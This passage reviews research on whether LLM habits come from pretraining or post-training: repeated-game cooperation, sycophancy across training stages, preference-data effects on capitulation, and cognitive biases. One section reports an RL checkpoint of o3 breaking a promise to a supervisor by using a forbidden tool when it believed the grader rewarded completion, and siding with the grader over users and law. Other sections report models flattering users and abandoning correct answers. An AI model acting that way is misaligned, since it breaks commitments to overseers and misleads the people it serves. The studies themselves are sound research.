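*Coopshift* seems to be the only experiment so far in which matched base and post-trained models play repeated games. Each base, SFT and "aligned" model from its seven families played copies of itself for 200 rounds. In the prompt, the chance of another round was 99%. Each model explained its choice before making it, and saw either the last two rounds or the last 40.

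The table shows average cooperation with 40 rounds visible, for the five games in which all players have the same role and two options.

| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with donations | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Contributing to a public good | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Restraint in using a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteering when one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
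| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Post-trained models cooperated less in every game, and most of the drop was already there after SFT. In the donation game and the public goods game, where every contribution raises the group's total, the post-trained groups also earned less.

Seeing more of the past also reduced cooperation more in post-trained models than in base models. Increasing the number of visible rounds from two to 40 lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points in the aligned models. Cooperation rose in five of the seven base models. The larger drop in post-trained models may be because they stop cooperating after a defection and are slow to resume, which gives their partners more defections to react to.

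The published averages can't confirm this, because they don't separate cooperation after cooperation from cooperation after defection. Suppose two copies of a model respond only to each other's last move. If *a* is their rate of cooperation after cooperation and *b* the rate after defection, then in the long run they cooperate in a share of rounds equal to

$$c = \frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

With *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.12, two copies cooperate about 54% of the time in the long run. Two players who each cooperate 54% of the time regardless of what the other does would have the same cooperation rate. If *b*, the responsive pair's rate of forgiveness, falls from 0.12 to 0.02, their cooperation drops to about 17%. Less forgiveness alone could produce a collapse like the one in the donation game, but more unprovoked defection could too.

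The base models' 54% in that game may not reflect a habit of cooperation, since it is close to the 50% expected from random choice and hardly changed as the benefit of a donation to others fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times its cost. But the base models weren't choosing at random in every game. They joined the group project 87% of the time and volunteered less as the cost of volunteering rose. By the five verdicts, post-training weakened cooperation in these families, but the strength of the base models' initial habit differs between games.

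The drop in cooperation after SFT counts against a simple version of the persona account, which predicts an increase. The result fits better with the shift toward textbook game theory in post-trained models' predictions of one-shot games. It also shows that choosing altruistic answers to written dilemmas, as the assistants tested by Cheung and colleagues did, does not necessarily mean cooperating over many rounds.

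One-shot games can be a misleading guide to how models behave in repeated play. In the public goods game, the aligned models cooperated about 9 points more than the SFT models in a single decision, but about 1 point less over 200 rounds. These are averages, and the model families differed widely.

A second test in the same study gave SFT and aligned models, but not base models, identical records of earlier public goods games. When more rounds were to follow, seeing a record lowered contributions by 16 points in the SFT models and 22 points in the aligned ones. When the prompt announced a final round, the record still lowered contributions, by 16 points in the SFT models and 12 in the aligned ones. The models therefore reacted to past behavior even when their choice could no longer influence anyone.

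A more direct test would have each base model and its post-trained versions play against the same scripted partner, which defects once and then cooperates again. The test would measure how often each model retaliates after the defection and how often it cooperates after the partner resumes cooperating. Nobody seems to have published both rates for a base model and a post-trained version of it.

### A pull toward the word "Cooperate"

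Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) study the internals of a matched pair of models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They first had four instruct models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt named the game, used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and told the model to maximize its own payoff. Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round, but Llama-3-8B cooperated in only 2% of rounds.

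The larger models were not unconditional cooperators. When they played Llama-3-8B, both sides ended up defecting nearly all the time.

The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. They divided the probability of "Cooperate" by the combined probability of "Cooperate" and "Defect".

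In the instruct version of Llama-3-8B, "Defect" was ahead of "Cooperate" for about the first three quarters of the 32 layers. "Cooperate" then rose to 95% near the end but fell to 39% in the final layer. In the base model, "Cooperate" passed 60% by layer 13, peaked at about 99% and stayed high to the end. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that pretraining created the tendency to cooperate and that instruction tuning restrains it.

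They also found a direction in the instruct model's activations that can influence this choice. Setting its strength at one layer, and only at the last token, moved the share of "Cooperate" answers smoothly from 0% to 92.5%, and the model still wrote fluent text. But when the researchers repeated the extraction on new prompts, they got a nearly unrelated direction that had little effect in the same test, so the method doesn't reliably recover the working direction.

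With a neutral description of the same game and the labels "Circle" and "Square" in place of "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three larger models cooperated in 36% to 52% of rounds, down from 100%. Llama-3-8B's cooperation rose from 2% to 72%, and the late surge toward cooperation inside the model disappeared. In six other social dilemmas with neutral labels and random payoffs, the larger models cooperated in at most 39% of rounds.

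Llama-3-8B's defection also seems to depend on the model recognizing the game. When the researchers removed the game's name and description but kept the payoffs and the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", its cooperation rose from 2% to about 51%. Neither its defection nor the larger models' perfect cooperation shows how these models treat partners in general.

The comparison with the base model has further weaknesses. The base model never played the game, and its reading comes from an earlier set of prompts. On those prompts, the instruct model's peak was about 80% instead of 95%. The prompts ended with an instruction to think step by step and then answer. In the examples the researchers give, the instruct model continued with "Please respond with your answer", so the lens was comparing two words that the model was not about to write. The prompts also listed "Cooperate" first, which could favor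 that word in a base model.

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results, Llama-3-70B had the highest final share for "Cooperate", at 82%, but defected in almost every round when it reasoned first. This contradicts the link they draw between the strength of the final layer's correction and how three models play when they reason step by step.

At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that pretraining gave one small model a preference for the word "Cooperate" over "Defect" in a familiar kind of text, and that post-training weakened this preference. This agrees with the direction of the *Coopshift* results, but a model can prefer the word without tending to cooperate, and the readings don't show whether the base model would retaliate or forgive.

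## At which stage of training yielding to others appears

Researchers have traced the stages of training in most detail for sycophancy, and since 2022 they have disagreed about whether models already show it after pretraining.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues gave models prompts in which invented users described themselves, stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed with a related claim. Larger models sided with the user far more often than smaller ones. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and even models with no RLHF were sycophantic. Perez and colleagues thought this might be expected, because many online discussions take place between people with similar views.

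The blogger nostalgebraist found the result startling, since a base model has no obvious reason to predict that a character called Assistant shares the user's opinions. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models. A score of 50% on this test means no bias toward the user's view. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, and an OpenAI researcher reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. The post-trained models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic. The older text-davinci-001 was much less so, although OpenAI had trained both it and text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers.

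Several explanations for the disagreement failed. Counting the cases in which the model preferred the user's answer, as Perez and colleagues had done, gave much the same result as averaging probabilities. Restoring the original ending of the prompt moved the scores by at most three points. One reader suspected that Anthropic's model without RLHF had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said it had not. Neither company had published its pretraining data, so outsiders couldn't check whether the two had trained their base models on different kinds of text.

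### Scores after every stage

Open models make it possible to look at the stages in between. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B after each stage of training. They used three tests:

- **Rebuttals.** The model answers a mathematical or medical question. If the answer is right, the user argues for a wrong one in four increasingly elaborate ways, the last of which includes a citation. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
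- **Opinions.** This is the test from 2022, and the score is how often the model takes the user's side.
- **Advice.** Users ask for advice or describe how they treated somebody. GPT-4o judges whether the reply validates their feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts their premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
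| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

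After supervised fine-tuning, every sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The 92% figure somewhat overstates how decisive SFT was on the opinion test, because a model with no leaning scores 50% on that test, not zero. Counting only the excess over 50%, OLMo 3 had 68% of its final leaning after SFT. Its largest increase on the test, 11.7 points, came from the reinforcement learning that follows preference training. All three base models also sided with the user more than 70% of the time, which is closer to Perez and colleagues' results than to nostalgebraist's.

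"Sycophancy" evidently covers behaviors that appear at different stages of training. In all three families, models gave way to rebuttals less often after SFT than base models did, while the advice score rose by 27 to 35 points. Within the advice score, validation and vagueness rose sharply at SFT, but base models already accepted users' premises at a high rate.

### Why these base models give way so often

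The base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their right answers, whereas Yao and colleagues had found that base models mostly keep theirs when a user objects. Much of the difference probably comes from what the user says, since a user who gives a rebuttal argues for a particular answer, while one who asks "Are you sure?" doesn't suggest another. When Yao and colleagues had the user name a wrong answer, Llama-3.1's base model switched about half the time. That is not far from the 59% for Tülu 3's base model, which is also Llama-3.1-8B.

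Base models also change their answers when nobody pushes them. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 60% of its attempts. If it gets one right and then tries again, it will be wrong 40% of the time. Yang and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, so their sycophancy scores include these errors.

In SmolLM3, the comparison of base and SFT models also skips mid-training, which cut the rebuttal score from 65.9% to 24.5%. SFT then more than doubled the score, so the model gave way more often after SFT than it had just before.

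### Looking for the source in the data

Yang and colleagues also asked which training data might be responsible. In each final model, they found a direction in the activations that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of the training data activate it. On average, SFT and preference examples activated it equally in SmolLM3, preference examples activated it more in OLMo 3, and SFT examples activated it more in Tülu 3. But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four datasets that activated the direction most in each family were all SFT datasets.

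This evidence supports their conclusion less firmly than the tests do. The highest-scoring datasets are full of named people and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly measure warmth. In preference training, a model also learns from the difference between two answers, and the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. Counting examples can't measure how much the model learns from that difference.

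### A verdict planted in advance

Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, so their test avoids unequal first answers. They used 240 short moral accounts to test 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Of those checkpoints, 504 were from pretraining.

In one account, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, and the researchers insert the reply "FINAL: wrong". The user then says they are fairly confident it was acceptable and asks for a final verdict, and the researchers measure the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable". They repeat the trial with "acceptable" as the inserted verdict, with a user who thinks the act was wrong, and with a neutral user who only mentions having looked at the question again this evening.

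The table gives invented probabilities that the second verdict is "wrong".

| Planted verdict | Neutral remark | User says "wrong" | User says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Acceptable | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Capitulation is the extra chance that the model drops the planted verdict when the user opposes it:

$$S_{\text{op}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\left[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\right]$$

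Here *r* is the planted verdict and "flip" is the probability of dropping it. That probability rises from 0.10 to 0.60 when "wrong" is planted and from 0.30 to 0.80 when "acceptable" is planted. Both increases are 0.50, so capitulation is 0.50.

Deference measures how far the second verdict follows the user's opinion, whichever verdict came before:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{4}\left[P(W,W)+P(A,W)-P(W,A)-P(A,A)\right]$$

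In each pair, the first letter is the planted verdict and the second is the user's opinion, with *W* for "wrong" and *A* for "acceptable". In the example, δ is 0.30. The maximum is 0.5, for a model that always repeats the user's opinion.

The neutral remark is an important control. Hermes-3 and Meta's instruct model both come from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. On the peanut account, Hermes-3's chance of dropping the verdict was 0.12 after a neutral remark and 0.94 after an opposing opinion, while the Meta model's was 0.49 and 0.60. The Meta model drops the verdict almost as often when nobody objects, so the 0.60 alone would overstate how much it gives in to users.

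### No common starting point

In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, the stage that introduces instruction data. Deference in these conversations also rose, but deference to an opinion in the user's only message hardly changed, so the increases were specific to conversations with a second turn.

Part of the jump came from the model keeping the planted verdict more often when nobody objected. Before mid-training, it dropped that verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, which capped its capitulation score at 0.54. The score could reach 0.59 only if that rate fell. Mid-training apparently made the model treat the earlier reply more as its own answer, and also made it more likely to give up that answer under pressure.

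Other lineages developed differently. Apertus 8B scored between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, although its pretraining data included instruction-style text. SFT then raised its score from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded to others at its first public checkpoint and showed no trend over the next 52. Huang and Cai do not claim that instruction data caused the jump in OLMo-3, because data, training objective and length of training all change together. Apertus also shows that such data don't always have this effect.

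Most lineages already yielded before post-training. Capitulation changed by a median of 0.11 between the base and released models, rising in some lineages and falling in others. By the five verdicts, the average amount of capitulation is therefore largely inherited from the base model, with some amplification or weakening.

### Which questions a model yields on

Post-training changed which accounts a model yields on much more than how much it yields overall. Huang and Cai compared the pattern of yielding across the 240 accounts because a model may yield to the same degree before and after post-training, but on different accounts.

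Some verdicts flip easily even without pressure, and two checkpoints could look alike just because they share those. The researchers therefore first predicted a released model's pattern from an earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers. They then added that checkpoint's own pattern of yielding and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error with unpressured answers and pattern}}{\text{error with unpressured answers alone}}$$

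A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the earlier pattern added nothing. The median for base models was 0.03. SFT checkpoints of OLMo-3 and Tülu 3 reached 0.39 to 0.89, and checkpoints after preference training generally reached 0.78 to 0.97. Tülu 3 8B's own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the prediction error, while another assistant built on the same base model removed 19%.

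So a base model's pattern is of very little use for predicting where its assistant will be vulnerable, even if the two yield equally often. However, this comparison covers only the differences between moral accounts that unpressured answers don't account for, and those answers account for a median of 71% of the differences within a model. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the OLMo-3 base model, without SFT, left much more of the base pattern in place, with values of 0.33 to 0.94, but those runs may also have changed the model less overall.

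A model's preference-trained checkpoint can help testers predict which items will make the model most sensitive to pressure. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of items on which Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive. A list based on its own preference-trained checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list based on a sibling model.

### A preference stage that doubled capitulation

The strongest evidence linking yielding to the preference stage comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They took 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand to acknowledge the mistake. OLMo-3 7B gave up 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the reinforcement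 learning that followed.

Human raters can't explain the increase. For about half of OLMo-3's preference pairs, the developers marked an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, without anyone comparing the two. They assumed that the large model's answer would usually be better. The large model also capitulates 22.5 times as often as the small one.

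DPO behaves as if each answer had a reward. When one model, *C*, writes every preferred answer and another, *R*, writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer *y*. Anything *C* does more often than *R* earns a positive reward, including habits that have nothing to do with quality. Blank and colleagues approximated this for capitulation by the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' capitulation rates. For the Qwen pair that is ln 22.5, or about 3.1, and exchanging the two models' roles turns it into −3.1.

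The model capitulated 12% of the time before this training. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35% with the original labels and lowered it to 0.6% with the labels reversed. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the logarithm accounted for about three quarters of the variation in capitulation.

The preference pairs show little sign of rewarding sycophancy. Only 4% of the dataset consists of longer conversations, and a search found 11 examples in which a user corrects a fact. Agreement was slightly rarer in preferred answers than in rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. A calculation like that of Shapira and colleagues, which treats each prompt separately, would therefore predict less sycophancy from these data, so the increase must come from what carries over between prompts.

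The effect does not come from a few bad examples. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce it, and training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced it in full. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a different detector from OLMo 3's preference data lowered sycophancy only slightly. Imitating the preferred answers through SFT produced less than half of the increase, but six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

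By contrast, Tülu 3's official preference training slightly reduced capitulation, in line with what both Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured. This training uses pairs of answers from a varied pool of models, with GPT-4 class judges choosing between them. When Blank and colleagues repeated the stage with answers from the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled. Whether preference training raises or lowers capitulation therefore depends on which models wrote the answers being compared.

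The OLMo 3 results of Blank and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Yang and colleagues. An increase from 12% to 32% multiplies the odds of giving way by about 3.5. The rebuttal score rose from 60.5% to 63.8% at the same stage, which multiplies the odds by only 1.15, so its higher starting point doesn't explain the smaller increase. Elaborate arguments with citations may overturn many answers regardless of training, while short objections to answers a model knows well may better reveal a change in its readiness to back down.

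Blank and colleagues did not test the base model. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 yielded less after SFT than before it, and that its rate of yielding then rose partway back toward the base model's in later training. Huang and Cai also found that the finished instruct model yields less than its base model. Preference training may therefore have increased OLMo 3's tendency to yield without being its source.

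### An early direction and a later habit

Researchers can also look for sycophancy inside a model before it shows in behavior. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B descriptions of a character called Alex, who had either a trait such as sycophancy or its opposite. They let the model continue the text and kept the continuations that showed the intended trait. For sycophancy, they then subtracted the average activations for the non-sycophantic Alex from those for the sycophantic one. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations during later prompts should make its text more sycophantic.

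Yielding to others appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Directions from early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant, although they were far from their final form. Pretraining had therefore produced something that post-training kept and could use, as the persona account predicts.

A model that can write a sycophantic character does not necessarily act like one. In Apertus, for example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a usable sycophancy direction at the earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, but Huang and Cai measured little capitulation until supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

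The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict about DPO. In OLMo-3, adding the sycophancy direction had less effect after DPO than before, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret as suppression, yet DPO raised capitulation in the tests by Blank and colleagues. The effect is the score with the direction added minus the score without it, so it can shrink because the model is less sycophantic with the direction or because it is more sycophantic without it. The two studies also test different behavior, open-ended replies in one and abandoned exam answers in the other.

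### Reinforcement learning and the grader

Reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check doesn't reward answers for pleasing people, but it could still produce a form of yielding to the software that assigns the score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

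A test of honesty used an early and a late checkpoint, with two copies of each fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to complete its task.

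| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader wants completion | Breaks promise if grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale that Højmark and colleagues use for their other tests. The late model kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader valued honesty, so it was not simply more dishonest.

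The model also did not become more obedient in general. All four checkpoints were tested with similar documents about neutral matters of coding style. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Its choices changed much less when those three conflicted with one another. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some coding tests and mixed on others. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better and concluded that this could not explain the increase.

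These results concern graders and do not show that reinforcement learning makes a model agree with users. A model that follows the grader would side with the user only when it expected the grader to approve. Redirection is the closest of the five verdicts, because the run strengthened the model's response to the grader and left its ranking of the other parties largely unchanged.

### What a base model and an SFT model imitate

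Current models are pretrained on assistant text as well as human text, so the stage at which a habit appears reveals its source less clearly than it would if pretraining used only human text.

*Olmo 3* keeps chats and question-answer sets out of the first pretraining stage, partly because such data have an outsized effect on test scores, and adds them in mid-training instead. The model is still called a base model after mid-training, though about 6% of that stage's 100 billion tokens are instructions with answers, including data from Tülu 3's SFT stage. Another 14% are question-answer pairs that language models wrote, some of them by turning Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and 8% are written-out reasoning, much of it from other models. The developers removed the chat markers because a base model trained on them kept printing them.

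Chatbot assistants influenced even the first stage of training. The developers selected web pages using a filter trained to prefer text resembling a set of positive examples, which included large collections of chatbot conversations. They then repeated the highest-ranked pages up to seven times in the training data.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) already lists 17 billion tokens of instruction data in the pool for OLMo 2's mid-training, and several of the matched-pair studies used an OLMo 2 base model. The suspicion about Qwen2.5's unusually compliant base model therefore applies to some degree to other base models. A recent base model can pick up a habit in pretraining that didn't come from human writing. The checkpoint before mid-training is a better stand-in for human text, though the filter has already shaped it.

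SFT trains a model to imitate text, as pretraining does, but other assistants often wrote that text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT data as mostly synthetic chat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data in their three model families came from leading models that had already been through preference training. The preference data that Sharma and colleagues studied would encourage flattery. If raters taught one of those leading models to flatter, a new model could learn flattery from its answers before any preference training of its own.

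Raters may therefore still have contributed to the large rise in flattering advice at SFT, which shows only that these models didn't need a preference stage of their own to acquire the habit. Yang and colleagues made a first attempt to separate the two by scoring answers that people had written on Reddit. In all three families, these answers activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT data or the preference data did. This would be expected if models acquire the habit from other assistants' answers, but the direction may also respond to the blunter, less formal style of Reddit answers.

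## Experiments that swap the training data between models

Comparing checkpoints shows when a habit changed, but not why. If a model gives in more often after SFT, it may have imitated its training examples, but almost any fine-tuning might have brought out the same habit in that base model, or a second run might have turned out differently by chance. Comparing assistants from two developers doesn't identify the cause either, because they differ in both base model and data.

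A swap can separate these causes. Researchers take two base models, A and B, and two instruction datasets, 1 and 2, and fine-tune each model on each dataset. If *s* is the strength of a habit in the four resulting models, then

$$\text{base effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{A1}+s_{A2})-(s_{B1}+s_{B2})\right]$$

$$\text{data effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{A1}+s_{B1})-(s_{A2}+s_{B2})\right]$$

Repeating every run with different random seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

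### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

The main swap experiment followed up on a puzzle from an ordinary before-and-after comparison. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested three human biases:

- **Decoy effect.** Adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the first two makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles but loses to.
- **Certainty effect.** People prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.
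- **Belief bias.** People judge an argument's logic partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

The score is the percentage of biased questions on which a model picks a target answer, minus the percentage on neutral versions of those questions. The table gives scores before and after tuning. The tuned GPT-3 model is text-davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF.

| Bias | GPT-3 | T5-11B | Mistral-7B |
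|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy, more expensive target | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

Most bias scores rose after instruction tuning, but some of the base models' low scores reflect trouble with the task. On the decoy questions, base GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, whatever it was. Base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, matching the instruct version's, when the prompt included a few unrelated choices to show the format. The other base models' scores stayed low even with these examples. *Instructed to Bias* left open whether the biases came from pretraining or from tuning.

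### Two base models, two datasets, three seeds

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data of T5-11B and OLMo-7B, a predecessor of OLMo 2. T5's usual instruction data is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks in which each example is one instruction with its answer. OLMo's is Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant. They chose this pair because the released versions had opposite biases. On belief bias with valid arguments, for example, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

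They fine-tuned each base model on each dataset with three seeds, producing 12 models. The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights being trained. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. A base model trained this way on its own usual data still made at least 85% of the released version's gain on MMLU.

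The tests for 30 of the 32 biases they measured come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). The model plays a manager in 200 scenarios and takes five tests per scenario for each bias. Most tests compare answers to two versions of a question and divide the difference by the larger answer. Suppose a model allocates 40% of a budget to a project, but 60% after the prompt asks whether it wants to go above 74%. Its score for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, is 20/60, or 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's bias runs in the same direction as the human one.

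Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. The gap was smaller for instruction data, with an average distance of 1.24 between models trained on the same data and 1.28 between models trained on different data. They also used a standard measure of grouping, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Grouping the models by base scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random.

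When the researchers clustered the models by their scores on individual scenarios, without using the base-model or training-data labels, the clusters matched the base models with two exceptions. Grouping by training data also scored above chance, but about half as high as grouping by base model. The base model therefore mattered more than the data, though the groups overlap a great deal.

Six models that other teams had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B gave a similar result, 0.096 for grouping by base and 0.014 for grouping by data. This result is useful because those teams trained all of the weights. But six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect split by base could happen by chance one time in ten.

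Itzhak and colleagues describe the biases as "surfaced, not introduced" by fine-tuning, and call the effects of instruction data and randomness minor. Chance plays a larger role in their published scores. Across the three seeds, the standard deviation of a bias score averages about 0.1, roughly as large as the typical score. Averaging the seeds reduces this noise, but the averaged scores of models retrained on their usual data still had a correlation of only 0.49 with the released version's scores for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which accounts for about a quarter and a third of the variation, respectively.

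### The bandwagon effect and status quo bias

The suite tests for the bandwagon effect and status quo bias, the two biases closest to the habits in this report. In the bandwagon test, the model chooses between two opinions, one labeled as the majority's. The test then swaps the opinions so that the label falls on the other one. A model that picks the majority's side both times shows the bandwagon effect. The status quo test works the same way, with one of two options labeled as the current state of affairs.

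The table shows the average score across three seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets. It also includes in-group bias (giving a reward to a member of one's own group) and, for comparison, belief bias on valid arguments. The appendix gives the scores for every seed.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.14) | −0.23 (−0.31 to −0.06) | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 0.10 (0.09 to 0.11) |
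| Bandwagon | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.27) | 0.12 (−0.01 to 0.23) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.31) | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Status quo | −0.23 (−0.53 to 0.27) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.04) | 0.19 (−0.01 to 0.52) |
| In-group | 0.14 (0.02 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.11 to 0.42) | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.71) | 0.19 (−0.08 to 0.67) |

Belief bias is the clearest example of the main result. Every OLMo model has a negative score and every T5 model has a positive one, whichever data they were trained on. The effect of the base model is −0.31 and the effect of the data is zero.

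Neither the base model nor the fine-tuning data clearly influences the bandwagon effect. The estimated effects are 0.03 for the base model and 0.06 for the data, with a standard error of about 0.07 based on the variation between seeds. The results for in-group bias are just as unclear. Three T5 models trained on the same Flan data with different seeds range from −0.08 to 0.67, so the seed alone can determine whether the bias appears absent or strong.

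The results for status quo bias are odder. Eight of the 12 models score within 0.06 of zero. The other four score −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 and 0.52, and all four are base models trained on their usual data. The base effect (−0.20) and the data effect (−0.23) are about equal, which might suggest that OLMo and Tulu-2 each lower the score while T5 and Flan each raise it. But one of the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scores above zero, and each effect has a standard error of about 0.15.

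The retrained models also match the released ones poorly here. The released Flan-T5 scored 0.86 on status quo bias, while its three retrained copies averaged 0.19. The swap therefore doesn't establish where these two biases come from, although its results are fairly clear for the full set of 32.

The status quo test may not measure default acceptance. The 20 released models that Malberg and colleagues tested had a clearly negative average status quo score, meaning that they preferred change. The experiments on preselected values found that models readily keep a number already filled in for them, but models may respond differently when a manager must choose between the current way and a new one. On the bandwagon effect, the released models averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

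### How both papers can be right

*Instructed to Bias* compared the level of a bias before and after tuning and found that tuning strengthens biases. The later swap experiment instead compared the pattern of biases among models that had all been tuned, and that pattern followed the base model.

Both pretraining and post-training affected belief bias on valid arguments. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03, so neither had a noticeable bias. After tuning, the released versions scored −0.32 and 0.50, respectively. In the swap, each model's bias kept the same direction whichever dataset it was tuned on. Tuning made the bias large enough to measure, and the base model determined its direction. Anyone who had compared only one model before and after tuning would have concluded that post-training created the bias.

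Itzhak and colleagues explain this by a latent bias that pretraining leaves in the model and tuning brings out. They assume this bias in their causal diagram but did not measure it. The two base models might instead learn different things about logic from the same examples. The models also differ in size and architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pretraining data.

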